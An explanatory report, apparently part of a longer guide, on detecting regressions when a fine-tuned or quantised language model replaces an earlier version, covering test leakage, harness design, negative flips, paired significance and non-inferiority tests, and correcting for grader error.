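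If test items leaked into the original model's training data, this affects the support company less than it would a public ranking, because the company's incumbent and candidate are both built on that model and the leak raises both scores. But a model that has memorized an answer may keep giving it after the underlying skill has weakened, so the test item won't reveal the loss. The leak is worse if the company itself fine-tunes the candidate on chats that are also in the test suite. To prevent this, it can set aside test conversations before training, keep all of a customer's messages on the same side of the split, and then search the training data for near-copies of the test conversations.

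Wrong answer keys are common even in carefully reviewed benchmarks. Three software engineers had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. When OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, it found that 59.4% had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is high partly because the audit selected problems that a good model often failed, but the faulty problems still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken.

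An incorrect answer key can make an improvement look like a regression. If the key contains an outdated refund rule, a candidate that has learned the current rule fails an item that the incumbent passes. Engineers call any item that only the incumbent passes a negative flip. Reading every negative flip is a quick way to find bad keys, because there are usually only a few dozen and they are the items that count against the candidate.

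Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the company saves 20 equally good checkpoints during training, and their scores on the suite vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best score will be about 1.9 points above that checkpoint's true level. If the company picks that checkpoint and reports the same score, it could hide a real loss of nearly two points. The company needs a held-out set that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between checkpoints or training runs.

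Keeping test items secret may not be enough if they closely resemble the training examples. When OpenAI tested for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it therefore took half of the test prompts from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. The support company could do something similar by having someone who doesn't work on the training data write part of the suite. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their comparison included only four private benchmarks, and saturation is a different problem from leaked answers.

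### Why hard prompts cannot give a failure rate

Prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly are efficient for finding faults but a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use, which depends on two kinds of request:

overall rate = h × (failure rate on hard requests) + (1 − h) × (failure rate on all others)

Here h is the share of hard requests in real traffic. A hard test set measures the failure rate on hard requests, but not h or the failure rate on other requests, which make up nearly all the traffic for most products.

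Suppose 50 of the support company's 50,000 daily conversations are hard. The candidate halves the failure rate on these but doubles the very low failure rate on the rest.

| | Failures on 50 hard conversations | Failures on 49,950 others | Bad replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 20%, or 10 a day | 0.1%, or about 50 a day | 60 |
| Candidate | 10%, or 5 a day | 0.2%, or about 100 a day | 105 |

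The hard prompts show a large improvement, while the number of bad replies rises by three quarters.

Reweighting can solve this problem only if the company knows how common each type of item is. If Spanish messages make up 20% of the suite but 4% of traffic, the company can make them count for 4% of the total score. It can't do this for prompts collected because a model failed on them, since nobody knows how often requests like those occur. Some of those prompts are also in the suite only because the incumbent failed by chance on something it usually passes, and it would do better on a second attempt even if the model hasn't changed.

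This kind of selection also favours the candidate. OpenAI built its jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models, so it expects those models to score lower. It also warns that error rates on its hardest safety prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Estimating the error rate in ordinary use requires an unselected sample of real conversations, which Williams and colleagues found is generally a better guide than hard prompts.

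### Running the suite on every candidate

The continual harness is the software that runs the suite and stores the results. It first runs the incumbent on every item, preferably several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The team saves these replies and compares every later candidate with them, which saves computation and keeps the reference the same across comparisons. If the company changes the assistant's instructions or its serving software, the saved replies no longer represent the version in use, and the team has to run the incumbent again.

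The team then records every setting other than the model itself and keeps it the same for both versions, including the prompts, the sampling settings (which control how random the replies are), the version of the grader (the program, model or person that scores a reply) and the serving configuration. Epoch AI, a research group, gives examples of how such settings can affect scores. The same model scored between 74% and 80% on a set of 198 multiple-choice questions under different prompts and temperature settings, though with so few questions chance could explain the whole range. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the software that operates the model as an agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11%. Some companies that host open models returned empty or cut-off replies, which were counted as wrong answers.

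Even a large developer can misconfigure its tests, as OpenAI did with the health benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra. It published the scores on September 3, 2026, and corrected them 19 days later. GitHub versions its prompts and test settings as it does its code, and changes one major thing at a time. If the support company changed its model and system prompt together, it would not know which one had caused a regression.

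The amount of testing can depend on how close a model is to release. The company might write 200 extra items for comparing checkpoints and run only those during training. Ten checkpoints would then need 2,000 replies instead of 10,000 for the main suite. The best checkpoint becomes the candidate, and the company runs the full suite on it, including the safety prompts and general benchmarks. The company should also rerun the suite when other parts of the system change, even if the model has not. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes to prompt templates, to the ranking of retrieved documents and to the documents themselves, and Anthropic adds runs on a regular schedule.

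For each item, the harness should store the reply, the grader's verdict, the item's slices and the exact settings, so that the team can see losses that are offset by gains in the average score. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions in six model families at judging how well documents answer search queries. Newer versions got many items wrong that their predecessors had got right, even when their overall scores improved. One of the two prompts tested caused many more of these losses than the other in nearly every family. A prompt tuned to the incumbent may therefore put the candidate at a disadvantage. If the company plans to serve the candidate with a new prompt, it should test the candidate with both the old and new prompts.

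Finally, the team replaces part of the suite on a schedule. The support company could hide 250 of its 1,000 items from everyone who works on training and replace them each quarter, moving the old ones to the set for comparing checkpoints. The candidate and the incumbent both have to answer the new items. The other 750 stay fixed so that scores are comparable over time. If a candidate matches the incumbent on the visible items but does clearly worse on the hidden ones, the team has probably tuned it to the visible items.

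### How Airbnb made its tests repeatable

Airbnb had trouble telling changes in its models from noise in its tests. Saberidokht explains in *From weeks to a day* that a language model wrote the reference answers, and that about three quarters of them changed when it wrote them again from the same inputs. The grader, also a language model, gave scores that varied by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements engineers were looking for were only 1% to 3%.

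Airbnb solved this with a cache, a store of earlier results that the system reuses. It saves each reference answer under its input and the settings that produced it, and each grade under the input, the model's reply, the grader's settings and the metric. When a new candidate gives a reply identical to an earlier one, the system reuses the old grade. More than half of the replies were identical across candidates, so the cache removed much of the noise and made the tests cheaper. It also lets a run that crashes at item 8,000 continue from there.

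The cache makes scores repeatable but not necessarily right, because the system reuses wrong grades too. It would also help the support company less, since two versions of a chat assistant rarely write the same paragraph word for word, though saving the reference answers would still be useful.

Faster testing let Airbnb change how it repairs models. Training a large adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters took days, and each new adapter could fail on inputs that had worked before. To fix a single bug, engineers now train a small patch on top of the existing adapter in less than an hour. The patch must cause no regression in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check the outputs the system is least certain about. The patch then goes to a canary release with automatic rollback the same day. Because patches can interfere with each other, Airbnb combines those that affect the same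 inputs, removes unused ones and retrains the main adapter when too many accumulate. Saberidokht does not report how many regressions these checks caught or missed, so the account is good evidence that same-day testing is practical, but not that it is thorough.

### Testing the version that users will get

Many companies quantise a model before serving it, storing its weights with fewer bits, so the model they serve differs from the one they trained. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The rounding changes most weights slightly and can turn a borderline refusal into a harmful answer. The support company should therefore run the full suite on the quantised candidate, with the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) that it will use for customers' requests. If it finds a regression,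 running the suite on the unquantised version too will show whether fine-tuning or quantisation caused it.

Faults in the surrounding software can look like faults in the model. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), engineers at the bank Nubank tested customer-service agents in simulated conversations, 100 of which took less than ten minutes. They caught a serving configuration that lacked the component for reading the model's tool calls. Without it, a support assistant could write a correct order lookup that never ran. The simulation used made-up responses for tools that change records, so it could not test the bank's real systems behind them.

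Airbnb found similar faults even though each component had passed its own tests. Its language detector misclassified messages that mixed languages, and a preprocessing step cut off a field that the model needed. Engineers now run a small set of inputs through the whole system for every release candidate. The set covers the most common kinds of traffic, with extra items for rare locales and past incidents.

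Safety prompts also need to be run on the model without its production filters. OpenAI does this to check the behaviour of the model itself. If the support company tested only the filtered system, a good filter could hide a large loss of safety in the candidate until a customer found a way around the filter.

### ReCatcher: three measures for generated code

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness for testing models that write Python code, and its results show how much a single score can miss. The harness gives the current model and the candidate the same programming tasks, ten times each, and compares their code on three measures. Unit tests, which run the code on set inputs and check the outputs, measure correctness. Programs that inspect the code without running it look for syntax errors, missing imports, duplication and poor readability. For tasks that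 both models solve, the harness runs each solution five times and compares speed and memory use.

The experiments used 164 short algorithmic tasks from HumanEval+ and 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, which are more practical. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of solutions with each fault, first for HumanEval+ and then for BigCodeBench. Positive numbers are regressions.

| Update | Incorrect code | Syntax errors | Missing imports or declarations |
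|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | −2.0 / −3.4 | +12.9 / +0.7 | +1.9 / −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin | −14.9 / −9.3 | +1.0 / +3.4 | −1.2 / −1.7 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | +18.7 / −6.7 | +9.0 / +30.8 | −3.5 / −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with other coding models | −26.0 / −2.0 | −1.2 / −0.3 | −0.8 / −1.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | −4.2 / +12.2 | +0.1 / +2.6 | +10.7 / +51.6 |
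| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | −3.5 / −11.4 | −0.6 / +0.3 | −10.6 / −28.3 |

Training on Kotlin, whose syntax differs from Python's, made both models better at solving the problems but more likely to write invalid Python. CodeLlama produced about 21 more solutions with syntax errors in each run of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. A team that checked only correctness would have seen a small improvement.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one. CodeLlama got worse when merged with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, whereas DeepSeek-Coder mostly improved when merged with other coding models. The type of model merged in plausibly explains the difference, but one merger of each kind is too few to establish a rule. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, correctness appeared to improve on one benchmark and regress on the other, so a team using only HumanEval+ would have drawn the wrong conclusion about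 practical tasks.

The speed results need more caution. GPT-4o-mini's code ran significantly slower than GPT-4o's on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. Abbassi and colleagues describe this as an 80% degradation in execution time, but the figure is the share of tasks on which the code was slower, not the size of the slowdown. GPT-4o's code was also faster than GPT-3.5-turbo's on 65% of the same tasks. GPT-4o may write faster code than both models, but the same pattern would appear if its solutions ran while the test machine was less busy. Timing GPT-4o's solutions again on another day would help distinguish these explanations.

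## Telling a real loss from noise in test scores

The incumbent gave 800 acceptable replies on the support company's 1,000 items, and the candidate gives 785, a drop from 80.0% to 78.5%. The candidate may be worse, but two equally good models could easily differ this much by chance. To judge which is more likely, the company also needs to know how many items went from acceptable to unacceptable and how many went the other way.

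### Where the noise comes from

The choice of test items is one source of noise. The company's 1,000 items stand in for everything customers might ask, and another 1,000 written with the same care would include slightly more or fewer hard ones. Another source is sampling, in which a language model picks each token at random from the likely ones, as it normally does. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. The same model can therefore answer a refund question well on one run and badly on the next.

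Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. They add up:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

Adding items to the suite reduces the effect of both on the score. Asking each item several times and averaging the results reduces only the second. With one pass-or-fail reply per item, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a score p on N items is:

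SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

On a 1,000-item test, the standard error of an 80% score is about 1.3 points, so a model whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score between 77.5% and 82.5%.

Some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a GPU adds them slightly affects the total. That order depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many requests the server processes together, which changes constantly in a live service. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%). Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

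Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In the usual 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation but takes more computation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method from Thinking Machines that keeps results the same whatever the batch size. The method slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and works only within one type of GPU. The support company can spend less by running both versions on the same hardware and software and measuring the noise that remains.

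### Measuring the noise with repeated runs

The simplest way to measure noise is to run one unchanged model several times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, agent software and temperature. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. One agent's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a team that ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point improvement.

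Scores tend to vary more between runs on agent tests than on ordinary benchmarks, because agents take many steps and an early difference can change the later ones. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, and almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The benchmark that varied most had only 100 questions.

Individual items can switch between pass and fail even when the total score barely changes. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran the same command twice on a Llama model at temperature zero, and 1.3% of 25,282 items switched. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% switched. Losses and gains nearly cancelled, so the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points. At those rates, the support company should expect 13 to 28 of its 1,000 items to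 switch even if it compares the incumbent with itself, and probably more at a higher temperature.

Kaplan calls the comparison of a model with itself a null test, and pairs it with a second check in which a team deliberately damages a model by a known amount to see whether the test detects the damage. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and gradually raised the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers, and its answers showed no detectable shift until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A test that finds no change is therefore evidence only for the settings tested, so a company that sometimes turns reasoning off to save money should test with it on and off.

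Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at temperature zero to reduce noise unless the model will also serve users at that temperature. Lowering the temperature can change the score itself. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, one agent solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. It can also make the noise harder to remove. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature zero, the model gets each item either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between items, and repeating the test doesn't reduce that variance.

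Generating several replies per item at the normal temperature works better, though each extra reply helps less. In a similar example, Miller calculates that two replies per item cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but that no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a much smaller benefit on a code benchmark, where repetition could narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

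Those figures concern one model's score. When two models answer the same items, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Random variation in the replies then makes up more of the remaining noise, so averaging many answers to each item helps more. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval's 164 problems and two typical models that solve about half of them. If the team treats the two scores as independent, they must differ by 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, as does averaging many answers. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

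The support company could sensibly start with two or three replies per item from each version, which Zhou finds is enough to estimate how much of the noise comes from the replies and how much from the items. But counting three replies to each of 1,000 items as 3,000 items would make the results look more certain than they are. On Zhou's benchmark, this mistake made the interval for predicting performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been. Repeating items also can't reveal a grader that consistently favours one version, because the same error recurs every time.

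### Negative flips

An item-by-item comparison of two models counts negative flips, the items that only the current model gets right. The term comes from research on image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures that the old one labelled correctly. In the paper's experiments, two copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of the images without changing the score.

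Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language models. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on several classification tasks, then repeated this with another random seed. On four of the tasks, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of items flipped from right to wrong. When they switched to a larger BERT on one task, the share of items that flipped from right to wrong was about eight times the gain in accuracy.

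In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to adapters on large language models and to tasks without a single right answer, such as summarising a conversation. They scored both versions' outputs against a reference and counted an item as a regression if the new version's score was lower. They also recorded the average size of the drop, since a slightly worse summary matters less than a useless one. To reduce flips, they trained an additional adapter that imitates the new model where it predicts the next token correctly and the old model where it does not. This removed up to 40% of the negative flips after an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

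Flips that come from the random seed reflect real differences between the two trained models, not measurement noise. A customer whose question flipped from right to wrong gets a worse answer. But the support company shouldn't blame its training data for every lost item, because another run on the same chats might have lost different ones.

Yan and colleagues calculate the negative flip rate as a share of all items, while some later papers calculate it as a share of the items that the old model got right. If the support company's new model fails 45 items that the old model got right, the rate is 4.5% by the first definition and 5.6% by the second.

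A single run per item also doesn't reliably identify which items have changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 overall, but while it did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions, it did reliably worse on 12.7%. On balance, results got worse in law and improved in the other three subjects. For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the ten-run results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions they flagged had not reliably changed.

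Cacioli's method probably counts too many changes as reliable, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every question. For the Llama pair, a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, its score out of ten will differ by at least that much in about half of all repeats. Many of the changes were still far too large to be explained by this noise. The median change among the reliably changed Llama questions was five answers in ten. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general finding that a small gain was the net result of large changes in both directions.

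### An exact test for paired results

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, turns counts of flips into a measure of evidence. Every item falls into one of four groups: both versions pass, both fail, only the incumbent passes (b items) or only the candidate passes (c items). Items on which the versions agree add equally to both scores, so the loss depends only on the other two groups:

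loss = (b − c) / N

If the candidate is neither better nor worse overall, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b losses in b + c tosses:

p = [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If only five items flip and all five are losses, p is 1/32, or about 0.03. Kübler and colleagues use this one-sided version because they want to detect only losses. The test is exact, so it works even with only a few flips.

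The support company's drop from 800 to 785 can arise in many ways. The table compares two of them with an ordinary test that treats the scores as independent. The last column gives the largest plausible loss, using a one-sided 95% limit.

| Analysis | Items lost | Items gained | p-value | Loss could be as large as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, many flips | 45 | 30 | 0.053 | 2.9 points |
| Paired, few flips | 20 | 5 | 0.002 | 2.3 points |
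| Unpaired | not used | not used | 0.20 | 4.5 points |

A result of 45 losses and 30 gains is borderline, while 20 losses and 5 gains is strong evidence that the candidate is worse, although the scores are the same in both cases. The unpaired test misses this evidence because it adds the uncertainty of both scores, including the variation in difficulty that the two versions share.

When each item has several replies, its score is a fraction and the coin-toss calculation no longer applies. For this case, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The program swaps the two versions' scores on randomly chosen items, recalculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a loss at least as large as the one originally measured.

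### How small a drop the test can detect

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon built their method for models that engineers have optimised to run more efficiently, for instance by quantising them. They compared optimised models with the originals on six benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, science and instruction-following. The benchmarks had 25,282 items in total, and the larger Llama model answered 20,282 of them.

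The team combines the benchmark results using three tests. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains as if all the benchmarks were one, and works best when the model has become slightly worse at everything. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulates how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong on any of the benchmarks. It works best when only one ability has suffered. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate p-values and falls between the other two. The team flags a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. In theory, this rule could flag up to 15% of undamaged models, although the rate was lower in simulations.

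| Version tested | Change in score (points) | Items flipped | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | No |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | No |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights only | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | Yes |
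| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | Yes |

Kübler and colleagues emphasise that they could detect a drop as small as 0.3 points, in the larger Llama with an 8-bit attention cache. This is the least secure of their positive results, because its p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence when they had three chances to find one below 0.05 on each of more than a dozen versions. The drop of 0.6 points is much safer evidence of what the method can detect with 20,000 items.

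The number of flips alone doesn't reliably show whether a model has got worse. Two of the 8-billion-parameter versions in the table flipped about 9% of items, but only one had clearly got worse. Looking at benchmarks separately can reveal a loss that barely changes the total. The version with 8-bit weights had nearly the same total as before, but on a set of graduate-level science questions it lost 17 items and gained only 4.

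The test works unchanged on fine-tuned models, since it uses only passes and failures, but its sensitivity won't be the same. The support company has 1,000 items, and fine-tuning may well flip more of them than quantisation does. Pooling is also riskier because a fine-tuned model is supposed to improve at its job, whereas an optimised one is supposed to behave like the original. Gains on support questions could therefore hide losses elsewhere unless the company tests the two areas separately.

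Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving time by removing items that are unlikely to flip, but this could do harm when testing fine-tuned models. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that nearly half of the items never changed. The remaining items still included more than 85% of the flips caused by two quantised versions. Quantisation acts rather like added noise, so it mostly affects borderline items, but fine-tuning can remove a skill that the old version had mastered. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, the new version did reliably worse on 105 questions that the old version had answered correctly at least eight times in ten. A company that kept only borderline items might delete the questions that would reveal such a loss.

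### Showing that any loss is small enough

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the candidate is safe to release. A suite of 20 items would almost never produce a significant loss, so a team that released every candidate without one would benefit from testing badly. Non-inferiority testing removes this incentive by making the team show that any loss is tolerable. Before testing, the team chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept. The candidate passes only if the upper limit on its loss is below the margin. For a paired comparison, that limit is:

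upper limit = (b − c)/N + 1.645 × √{[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N}

The second term allows for chance, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit.

Suppose the support company sets a margin of 2 points. With 45 losses and 30 gains, the observed loss is 1.5 points and the upper limit is 2.9, so the candidate fails even though the company hasn't proved a loss. The true loss could be almost zero or well above the margin, and testing more items would help show which. With 20 losses and 5 gains, the upper limit is 2.3 points and the candidate fails again. With a margin of 3 points, the candidate would pass in both cases, but in the second the company would knowingly accept a small but real loss.

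Choosing the margin requires a judgment about how large a loss is acceptable for customers, which can't be calculated from statistics alone. If the test items resembled ordinary traffic, a loss of 2 points would mean 1,000 more bad replies a day. The company has to choose the margin before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to pick one that the candidate meets.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, uses a closely related method called an equivalence test. It checks, item by item, whether scores at temperature zero differ meaningfully in either direction from scores at each model's default temperature. This suits a team that wants two procedures to be interchangeable. A release decision needs only the one-sided version, because a much higher score is no reason to reject a candidate.

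The required number of items depends on the flip rate f (gains and losses together) and the margin m. If there is no true loss, the standard error of the difference is √(f/N). For an 80% chance of passing, the margin has to be about 2.49 standard errors, which gives:

N = 6.18 × f / m²

| Share of items that flip | Items for a 2-point margin | Items for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 390 | 1,550 |
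| 7.5% | 1,160 | 4,640 |
| 16% | 2,470 | 9,890 |

The first two rows match the two versions of the support company's result. The third is a cautious guess for a team that hasn't yet compared any candidates. It is based on Wang's rule of thumb that the difference between two typical models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. The support company's suite is slightly too small for a 2-point margin at a flip rate of 7.5%, since a harmless candidate would pass only about three times in four. A candidate that is truly half a point worse needs about 2,060 items for the same 80% chance of passing, because its real loss is closer to the margin. These calculations apply to average quality and don't help detect rare faults.

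### Related items and many comparisons

The tests so far assume that items are independent. That is wrong if the suite contains several versions of one question, as it will if the company writes variations on past failures. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for related items. Allowing for them tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a set of mathematics problems in several languages.

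If the company's 1,000 items are really 200 questions in five wordings each, and the score changes among the wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average change is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be if the items were independent. In the case with 45 losses and 30 gains, the standard error rises from about 0.9 to 1.5 points and the p-value from about 0.05 to 0.16, so a loss that looked borderline could easily be due to chance.

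The remedy is to treat each group of related items as one unit. Kaplan, who wrote six wordings of most questions, resamples whole questions, keeping the wordings of each together. For the support company, a program would draw 200 groups at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the loss. It would do this thousands of times, and the spread of the results would give the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) presents an open-source library that handles paired comparisons, related items and multiple tests, so a team doesn't have to write this code.

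Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If the company tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. This stricter threshold can miss large losses in small slices. In the earlier Spanish example, eight losses among 40 items and no gains would give a p-value of 1/256, or 0.004, which is above the corrected threshold even though a fifth of the slice has broken.

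Looking only at the total would avoid the correction but miss damage limited to one area. In an early trial of Kaplan's method, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of them shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and based the reported results on the new questions alone. The support company could choose in advance a few slices where a loss would be most serious, such as refunds and cancellations, and apply the correction to those. If any other slice looks bad, the company could read the lost items and, as Kaplan did, write new ones for a second test. It should also fix the number of items beforehand, because checking after every hundred and stopping at the first bad result creates false alarms, just as checking many slices does.

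If a candidate must pass a non-inferiority test on every slice, adding slices makes a good model much more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to pass. With 20 independent slices and an 80% chance of passing each, a harmless candidate would pass them all only about 1% of the time. A team that wants strict margins on many slices needs far more items in each, or wider margins for the less important ones.

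### Whether cheap signals can predict the flips

A team could save a lot of grading if it could tell from the models' outputs which items had probably flipped. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether this is possible in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied updates between released versions of open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Some of their signals use one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model assigns to its own reply than the old model assigns to that same reply.

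Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen item that didn't flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a large multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.63 across all questions. It scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly, but a team without an answer key doesn't know which those are. Comparisons between versions helped more often on code and harder mathematics, though the best signal varied from one update to the next. Combining signals rarely did better than using the best one alone.

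Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three selected examples, the better signal in each caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips. But the old model got some of the rerouted requests wrong where the new one would have been right, so only one example showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. That gain came from a benchmark of 164 problems with 17 negative flips, and the researchers chose the signal after seeing the results.

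KL divergence serves as an early warning of general forgetting, but like the other signals tested, it didn't reliably identify the individual items that broke. The support company could use such signals to decide which replies people should read first, but it still has to grade both versions on the whole suite.

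## Checking the graders before trusting the scores

The calculations so far assume that every "acceptable" or "unacceptable" verdict is correct. But teams that test each candidate on thousands of prompts use a language model for most of the grading, and model graders make mistakes. If a grader makes the same mistakes on both versions, a real difference looks smaller, but the better version still scores higher. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, though, and grading errors caused by the new style can create a false regression or hide a real one.

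### How grading errors distort a failure rate

Two numbers describe a grader that looks for harmful replies. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it doesn't flag. The rate it reports mixes harmful replies with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the support company's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and 1% of the incumbent's replies are harmful. The grader flags 3.9% of all replies, and about three in four of those flags are false alarms. If 2% of the candidate's replies are harmful, the grader flags 4.7%, so the flag rate rises by only about a fifth when the rate of harmful replies doubles.

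A team that knows the error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model graders. The paper treated human votes between pairs of chatbots as the truth, and the correction removed most of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates.

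The correction works only if the grader's error rates are accurate for the model under test. In the last row of the table, the candidate is no more harmful than the incumbent, but its writing style triggers more false alarms, which lowers the grader's specificity to 0.95.

| Replies graded | True harmful rate | Specificity | Observed rate | Corrected with the incumbent's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
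| Incumbent | 1% | 0.97 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Candidate, twice as harmful | 2% | 0.97 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Candidate, equally harmful, new style | 1% | 0.95 | 5.9% | 3.3% |

A two-point change in the grader's specificity changes the observed rate more than a real doubling of harm does. Correcting the candidate's score with error rates measured on the incumbent doesn't help, because the company would then conclude that harm had tripled.

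Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of human labelling. If people label 200 harmless replies and the grader has wrongly flagged six of them, its true false-alarm rate could be between about 1.4% and 6.4%. An observed rate of 3.9% would then fit a true rate between zero and 2.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a calibration of similar size, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which puts its specificity between about 91% and 99%. The paper's confidence intervals include this uncertainty because they were calculated by resampling the counts.

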